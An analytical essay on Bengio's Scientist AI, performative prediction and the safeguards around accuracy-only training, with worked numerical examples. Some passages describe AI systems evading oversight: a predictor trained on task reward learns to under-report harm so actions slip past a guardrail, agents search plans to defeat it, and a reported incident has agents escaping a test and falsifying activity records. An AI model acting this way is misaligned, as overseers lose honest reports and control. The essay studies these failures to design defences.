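| Logarithmic score with frosty nights counted twice | Yes | No |
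| Rewards from live results | No | Not in general |

Training on live results breaks the no-feedback requirement by definition. Bengio and colleagues say it takes a system outside the setting they analyze and brings back the pressure they want to exclude. The requirement allows developers to add a new season's frosts to the training records, but not to use that season's bills as the reward.

Choosing among finished models by their results also breaks the requirement, but the number of models limits the added risk. A company that trains ten predictors independently and keeps the one with the best live results can raise the chance of a dangerous predictor at most tenfold, because one of the ten must already have been dangerous. Live training can select for good live results over millions of small updates, so this argument gives no comparable limit on $C$.

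### A guardrail whose limit moves

Suppose an AI agent does routine work for a company, and a guardrail blocks any action whose predicted chance of harm is 1 percent or more. This is simpler than LawZero's rule, which compares two risks. To make the system more useful, the developers retrain the predictor on results, with a reward of 1 for each completed task, a penalty of 50 for each harm, and zero for a blocked action. If an action with true risk $p$ goes ahead and completes its task, the expected reward is $1-50p$.

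| True risk | After an honest report | Expected reward if allowed | Report that training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Allowed | 0.75 | Below 1% |
| 1.5% | Blocked | 0.25 | Below 1% |
| 1.9% | Blocked | 0.05 | Below 1% |
| 2.5% | Blocked | −0.25 | 1% or more |

If the predictor reports a true risk of 1.5 percent, the guardrail blocks the action and the reward is zero. If it reports 0.99 percent instead, the guardrail allows the action and the average reward is 0.25. Training therefore pushes the predictor to report less than 1 percent whenever the true risk is between 1 and 2 percent. This raises the guardrail's effective limit from 1 to 2 percent, although nobody has changed its settings.

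The predictor can do this without a model of the guardrail, by subtracting about 0.7 from the log-odds of every harm estimate. A single constant in the network's last layer can produce that shift.

An accuracy score offers little protection against false reports at such low probabilities. Reporting 0.99 percent instead of 1.5 percent worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.000026, so a weight of just over 0.01 percent on the task reward is enough to give the false report a higher expected total score. The logarithmic score penalizes the same error about 44 times as heavily, but a weight of 0.5 percent on the reward is still enough to favor the false report.

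A penalty of 100 would remove the incentive, because an action would then break even at a risk of exactly 1 percent. With a penalty of 200, training would favor exaggerating risks between 0.5 and 1 percent, which would block actions that people meant to allow. The match is also fragile, because if the company notices only half of all harms, a penalty of 100 works like a penalty of 50 and the limit moves back to 2 percent.

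An audit would struggle to catch the change. If the true risks of the misreported actions are spread evenly between 1 and 2 percent, these actions would cause harm 1.5 percent of the time, despite reports just under 1 percent. A standard statistical test would need about 2,800 of them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between the reported and actual rates, and about 40 would end in harm. Bengio and colleagues' measure of overconfidence would also miss nearly all of these reports, since it counts a low report as a failure only when the posterior is more than twice as high.

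The company may have been right that a 1.5 percent risk was worth taking. If so, it could leave the predictor unchanged and raise the limit to 2 percent, and everyone who relies on the guardrail could see the change.

### Hidden optimizers and unreported knowledge

A network trained for accuracy could still contain an inner optimizer with its own goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimizer would have to lower many harm estimates in a coordinated way to cause serious harm, and that the training loss penalizes each departure from the posterior. They also require a minimum share of training questions to be the kind used for the guardrail, so that errors on those questions affect the loss.

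However, an inner optimizer is the kind of mechanism that coordinates errors. If a network contains one, 10,000 wrong approvals no longer require 10,000 separate coincidences, so the risk depends on how often training produces such a network. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. But training can favor some of the mechanisms that agentic predictors use, because those mechanisms improve prediction. Leela's chess network, for example, learned to look ahead. Looking ahead in chess is very different from scheming against a guardrail, but the example shows why the claim that $C$ is small needs evidence.

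The ELK in Bengio's title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally. In Scientist AI, the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. A plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion produces inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes. Knowledge the system can't put into words may still stay hidden. Bengio says such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and considers this enough for safety.

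The distinction between a lie and an omission is less reassuring for a guardrail than for a research assistant. If a network has encoded signs of danger but outputs a risk estimate of 0.5 percent, the action goes ahead in either case. Bengio and colleagues respond that a well-trained predictor should rarely give such a confident estimate when the posterior is less certain, and that developers can set stricter limits where errors are likely.

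### Can anyone build it in time?

Bengio told the podcast producer 80,000 Hours that the approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. Those are large changes. The full design doesn't start from an existing language model, because such a model may already have picked up human drives. Developers also need to train the predictor to answer questions about what would happen if it gave a particular answer, and Fornasiere and colleagues call answering these questions accurately an open problem. They say the work is underway and involves testing each component at increasing scales.

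Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast in 2026, says Bengio thinks the new architecture need not cost more and that developers could build it in stages. He also reports that critics doubt it would be so technically solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late, because leading systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists.

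*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues instead that even a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent. The guardrail example supports a limited version of this claim. A truthful predictor becomes part of an agent once somebody connects it to actions, and choosing the goals and limits is as hard as before. But people can at least examine goals and limits written into the scaffold, unlike goals hidden in a network's weights.

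### Agents built around the predictor

Customers mostly want AI that can carry out tasks. Wiblin reports that Bengio has extended the design and believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The published bound doesn't cover such agents, and LawZero describes them as a subject of current research.

An agent can defeat a guardrail by trying many plans, even if the predictor behind it has no goal and its errors are unintentional. Suppose the agent generates 1,000 plans that each have a 5 percent risk of harm, and the predictor mistakenly rates one such plan in 200 below the 1 percent limit. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one plan gets through is over 99 percent. Limiting how many plans the agent may submit would help, as would a stricter threshold for plans that come out of a long search.

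The predictor also depends on accurate information about what the agent is doing. *AI Safety* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some had developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7 percent of the agents investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. An honest predictor that received only the false record could still report a low risk. *AI Safety* therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring through a channel the agent can't alter.

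## What accuracy-only training prevents and what it leaves open

Scientist AI requires a predictor whose training doesn't reward it for the effects of its answers. Developers can partly meet this requirement by training an ordinary network only for accuracy, on events that have already happened. This removes any direct reward for exaggerating to a distrustful farmer, getting an agent's plan past a guardrail or pleasing a rater.

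Accuracy-only training gives limited protection. Developers often retrain on outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. They or their customers may choose among finished predictors based on the results of using them. Anyone can also connect a predictor trained only for accuracy to a program that searches for the best action.

### A forecast that helps cause a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's estimate of the chance that a bank will suffer a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money that the bank fails. A high number frightens readers into withdrawing. If the paper publishes $q$, let the chance of a run be

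$$f(q) = 0.18 + 0.4q.$$

Only a forecast of 30 percent comes true, in the sense that publishing it produces a 30 percent chance. If the predictor learns from what happens after publication, its expected Brier score is

$$(q-f)^2 + f(1-f).$$

The first term is the error in the forecast, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is. Both now depend on $q$.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
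|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0.180 |
| 15% | 24% | 0.191 |
| 30% (honest) | 30% | 0.210 |
| 60% | 42% | 0.276 |

Forecasting a zero chance of a run gets the best score, even though a run follows 18 percent of the time. The forecast's error adds 0.032 to the score, where lower is better, but the forecast also calms depositors, which makes the outcome more predictable and lowers the score by 0.062.

Depositors might welcome that lie. But if the honest forecast for a weaker bank is 70 percent and readers respond just as strongly, the predictor scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the chance of a run to 82 percent.

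Small misreports can also improve the expected score. Near the honest report, the error term is almost flat, while the predictability term has a slope of $0.4 \times (1 - 2\times 0.3) = 0.16$. The slope is zero only if the forecast has no influence or the honest forecast is exactly 50 percent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version. For any strictly proper score, people can react in ways that make the only honest forecast suboptimal, and under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring report is almost never honest.

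In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studied the same kind of reaction and added fines for misreporting. In the bank example, an expected fine equal to the squared misreport raises the best forecast from zero to 23 percent. A fine ten times as large raises it to 29 percent, still short of 30. Paying the forecaster a fixed salary and relying only on the fines would make honesty optimal. But this assumes that auditors are more likely to catch larger misreports, so they already need some idea of the true probability. Chan also says it is unclear how anyone would impose such fines on an algorithm.

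The direction of the misreport depends on how people react. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts pull the outcome towards 50 percent, for example when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home. The forecaster then does best by making its forecasts less extreme.

### Two outcomes and more than two

Some scores are less prone to this than others. With the logarithmic score, the best-scoring forecast in the bank example is about 15 percent when the actual chance is 24 percent, an error of about 9 percentage points instead of 18.

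For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable score can make the error as small as the developer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. The score's penalties grow exponentially with the forecast, at a rate set by $K$, and the error in the bank example is $0.4/K$. Keeping the error to one percentage point takes $K=40$, and a small misreport near 67 percent is then penalized almost 800 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50 percent. Training on this score would put little pressure on a network to get the middling probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a tight guarantee has this defect.

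With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. When influence is weak, the error grows at least in proportion to it. This limit applies to many forecasts, including a language model's choice of the next word, because they have far more than two possible outcomes.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five outcomes, using the Brier score and randomly generated reactions. In the 948 simulations that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, and in a quarter of them it was more than 0.138. The reactions were artificial, so we can't infer from these figures how large the errors would be in practice.

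*Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses whether public odds on an election change the result by affecting donors, journalists and campaigns. This influence is difficult to measure because these groups also follow polls, debates and private data, so researchers would need something like a natural experiment to isolate the effect of the odds.

Forecasting the result of each possible reaction separately can help here, as with the two repairs. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast gives more than a 50 percent chance of many Covid cases, and distancing always works. A single forecast can't be right, because predicting many cases triggers the distancing that prevents them, and predicting few allows many to occur. Boeken and colleagues point out that a pair of forecasts can be right, one predicting many cases without distancing and the other predicting few with it.

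A forecaster trying to maximize its score might still misstate one of the two forecasts to influence the officials, as with the factory's repairs. But Boeken and colleagues prove that if the model can represent the truth, fitting both forecasts to recorded data, with each outcome treated as given, makes them correct for the policies that officials try. Retraining then leaves them unchanged. This is less useful for the bank, where the withdrawals are the outcome, so a forecast such as "If depositors panic, there will be a run" is true but unhelpful.

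### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

In the bank example, training can lead to a forecast of 30 percent or zero, depending on how the program uses the results. *Performative Prediction* defines the two targets. A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best predictor for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on them wouldn't change it. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data that its own deployment would produce. The stable forecast for the bank is 30 percent and the optimal one is zero. As *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) puts it, stability concerns good predictions "in hindsight", while optimality depends on data that a different predictor would have produced.

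Ordinary retraining treats the latest outcomes as fixed. If the newspaper first publishes a forecast of zero, runs occur 18 percent of the time and retraining moves the forecast to 18 percent. The next versions report 25, 28 and 29 percent, approaching 30 percent, where the forecast matches the rate of runs it produces. *Performative Prediction* proves that retraining converges when the loss is suitably curved and outcomes don't respond too sharply to the model. Without those conditions, the model can keep changing forever.

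A program that publishes several forecasts, compares their live scores and moves towards the best is instead searching for the optimal forecast, which is zero. Both programs use only the Brier score.

Stable forecasts match the probabilities that result from publishing them, but they can still do damage. In a version of the bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, three forecasts are stable: 10, 60 and 90 percent. Retraining from a forecast slightly below 60 percent leads gradually down to 10, and retraining from slightly above leads up to 90. Both endpoints have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score doesn't favor the one where the bank is safer. The starting forecast therefore determines which endpoint the bank reaches, even though training never rewarded the predictor for causing a run.

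Hospitals could get into similar loops. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients are likely to die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from those patients, more of them die, and the new records seem to confirm the model. A model that predicts readmissions can instead look wrong because its warnings lead to extra care that keeps patients out of the hospital.

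### Training that reveals a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether training a predictor only for accuracy teaches it to change the data. In the simplest test, a predictor repeatedly forecasts two random numbers that each average zero. Forecasting zero for both is best in any single round. But if the forecast for one of them is above 0.5, the other stops varying in the next round, so it can be predicted perfectly. The predictor can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger error now.

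Predictors trained with ordinary gradient training almost never learned to make forecasts that would make later outcomes easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many predictors side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss was the same, but with large populations the predictors often learned this behavior. Copying happened after earlier forecasts had taken effect, so it favored predictors whose past forecasts had made the present easy to predict.

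Krueger and colleagues say the incentive was hidden from gradient training and that population-based training revealed it. They therefore say training on old data may be a brittle safeguard when developers don't understand what keeps the incentive hidden.

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news service that predicts which kind of article each user will click. Showing an article increases the user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Adding population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only in predictors that were more than 60 percent accurate. They built how users react to articles into the simulation, so it can't show how strong those reactions are on a real news site.

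They also tried moving the predictors between copies of the environment after every round, so that the benefit of one predictor's manipulation went to another. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Choosing the winner by its results

People can do the same thing as population-based training when they choose a predictor. Suppose ten firms each train a frost predictor only for accuracy. By chance, some predictors slightly overstate the probability of frost and others slightly understate it, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A growers' cooperative tries all ten and buys the one whose users had the lowest bills. Its members distrust forecasts and tend to protect their crops too late, so a predictor that overstates the probability of frost saves them money.

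If the bills depended only on this bias, the cooperative would buy the predictor that exaggerates most. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 4.6 points here. Weather and other chance factors also affect the bills. If the correlation between bias and savings is 0.5, the expected bias of the purchased predictor is half as large.

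| Predictors compared | Expected bias if bills depend only on bias | Expected bias at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points | 4.9 points |

None of the firms rewarded exaggeration, and all of them could publish their training code without revealing a problem. The same thing happens at a single firm that saves 100 versions of a network during training and releases the one that did best for customers.

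A single choice has a limited effect because it can only pick from existing errors. Repeated choices are more worrying. Suppose that each year every firm copies the winner, retraining removes half of the winner's bias, and new differences of the same size appear. If bills depend only on bias, the winner's bias eventually settles at about 9 points, twice what a single choice among ten would produce.

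The cooperative could avoid this by comparing Brier scores on the same nights, since nobody's forecast affects the frost. This comparison doesn't work for the bank. Among versions that forecast 25, 30 and 35 percent, the 25 percent version gets the best live score, so choosing by accuracy also selects the misreport.

### Searching over an honest predictor's answers

A person or program can use accurate predictions to influence what others do, and accuracy-only training puts no limit on the goals they pursue. The company that rents out frost-protection equipment could use a predictor to find out how many farmers would rent equipment after seeing each possible forecast, then publish the forecast that brings in the most money. The predictor's answers would all be true, but the published forecast would be as manipulative as one from a network trained on rental income.

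Even with a good goal, a planner that searches many options tends to choose ones that the predictor overrates, just as an agent can find plans that a guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans whose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For 900 familiar plans, the predictor's errors average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. For the other 100, which are unlike anything in the predictor's training data, the errors also average 0 but have a standard deviation of 2.

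| | Highest predicted value, on average | That plan's true value, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar plans | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 unfamiliar plans | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The planner nearly always picks an unfamiliar plan and gets about a third of what the familiar plan with the highest prediction would have delivered. This happens because the search chooses the highest predictions, which include the largest overestimates, and not because anything in the predictor favors unfamiliar plans.

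A predictor that correctly allowed for its own uncertainty would avoid this. It would cut its estimates for unfamiliar plans to a fifth, so the best of them would have an estimated value of 1.1, and the planner would pick a familiar one. A strictly proper score rewards this adjustment, but only on the cases in the training data. If those include few unusual plans, a predictor can have an excellent average score and still be badly overconfident about the plans that a powerful search finds.

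Developers could add the results of the chosen plans to the training data. But the predictor would learn nothing about good plans it had underrated because, like the untried repair, they would not be carried out. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's predicted score is simpler, though it sometimes rules out a good plan.

### What accuracy-only training costs

In studies comparing accuracy training with decision training, which one produces better decisions depends mostly on whether the model can represent the true relationship. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* gives a simple case in which the best action changes when an input crosses an unknown threshold. With $n$ training examples, the average regret (how much worse the chosen actions are than the best ones) falls roughly as $1/n$ for accuracy training and $1/n^{2/3}$ for decision training. Eight times as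 much data therefore cuts regret to about an eighth with accuracy training, but only to about a quarter with decision training. Two thresholds in the same gap between neighboring examples have the same decision loss, even though their prediction errors differ.

The paper then tested routes across a 5-by-5 grid of points, using travel costs that depended on the inputs in a complicated way:

| Model | Method with better decisions |
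|---|---|
| Has exactly the right form | Accuracy training |
| Too simple (a straight-line formula) | Decision training |
| Flexible, with no fixed form | Accuracy training |

The last row matters most for modern networks. A flexible model trained for accuracy made decisions almost as good as those of a model with the right form. Decision training produced the best routes the linear model could give, but those routes could still be poor.

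*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern for problems with curved costs. When the model has the right form and enough data, accuracy training gives a better distribution of extra costs, both on average and in the bad cases. The order reverses when the model has the wrong form.

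Real models are rarely exactly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the error from a model's form with the random error from limited data. Accuracy training does better when the error from form is much smaller than the random error, and decision training does better when it is much larger. When the two are similar, either can do better. More data therefore favor decision training for a rigid model, because the random error shrinks while the error from form remains. In Raeth and Ludwig's flexible weather model, by contrast, the benefit of decision training faded as the data increased.

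Accuracy-only training may therefore lead to only slightly worse decisions when a network is large and has plenty of relevant data, but it can lead to much worse ones when the network is small. In the Indian phone-call trial, it would have meant losing about two-thirds of the benefit, which is a lot to give up when people use the network's probabilities only to choose whom to call.

Before accepting such a loss, developers can use a more flexible model, collect more data near the point where the decision changes, or use a strictly proper score that puts extra weight on forecasts near that point. The last option still counts as accuracy-only training.

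### Comparing the safeguards

Developers can combine several safeguards, since each deals with a different source of trouble.

| Safeguard | Decision reward in the loss | Forecasts that change outcomes | Selection by results | Search for the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decision layer | Prevents it from reaching the forecast | No help | Some help | No help |
| Accuracy score as an anchor | Some help | No help | No help | No help |
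| Frozen data | No help | Removes the reward for steering | No help | No help |
| Blocked gradients | Some help | Removes the reward in gradient training | No help | No help |
| Independent accuracy audits | Find some errors | Find some errors | Find some errors | Help if they cover the chosen plans |
| Published training objectives | Reveal it | Reveal some risks | Reveal it if they include the selection rule | No help |

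A separate decision layer takes an accuracy-trained forecast and adapts the action to each user's costs. The cooperative can then adjust that layer instead of looking for a predictor that exaggerates. An outsider can check the predictor by requesting forecasts as two customers with different costs but the same weather data. The forecasts should be identical and match the frost records.

An anchor is harder to check because its strength depends on the units of the decision loss, as with the distrustful farmer. An auditor needs the full formula and should calculate the best report for several kinds of user, including some who react badly to forecasts.

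Frozen data prevent steering during training only if the outcomes predate the forecasts being trained. Even then, the data can contain the effects of an older model, such as deaths that followed its warnings. Before release, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the data, a short code that would change if anyone altered a record. Auditors could later confirm that the data were the same and check the dates. They would have to repeat some of the training to confirm that the developer used no other data.

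With blocked gradients, the program treats the outcome as a constant when it calculates how to change the weights, even if the forecast influenced the outcome. At the honest 30 percent forecast for the bank, the full gradient is 0.16 and pushes the forecast down, while the blocked gradient is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of training can settle on honest forecasts when the forecasts' influence is weak enough. Reading the code may not reveal every way live results affect training, so auditors could also run the developer's whole training program on Krueger and colleagues' simple test to see whether it learns to manipulate the second number. A program that passes may still fail in a more complicated setting.

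Accuracy audits need the least cooperation from the developer because they use only the forecasts and the outcomes. If a predictor reported 15 percent when the chance was 24, an audit of about 145 independent forecasts would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error. Bank runs are so rare that collecting enough data could take decades. Accuracy audits also miss self-fulfilling forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. To measure the forecasts' influence, auditors could have the newspaper withhold randomly chosen forecasts, then compare outcomes with and without publication.

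A published training objective should state the reward, any rescaling, the rule for choosing a model, where the outcomes came from, and how many candidate models the developer trained. Auditors with access to the training logs could check most of this. The final choice of model is the hardest part to verify, because a manager can read the customers' results and pick a version without leaving any trace in the code.
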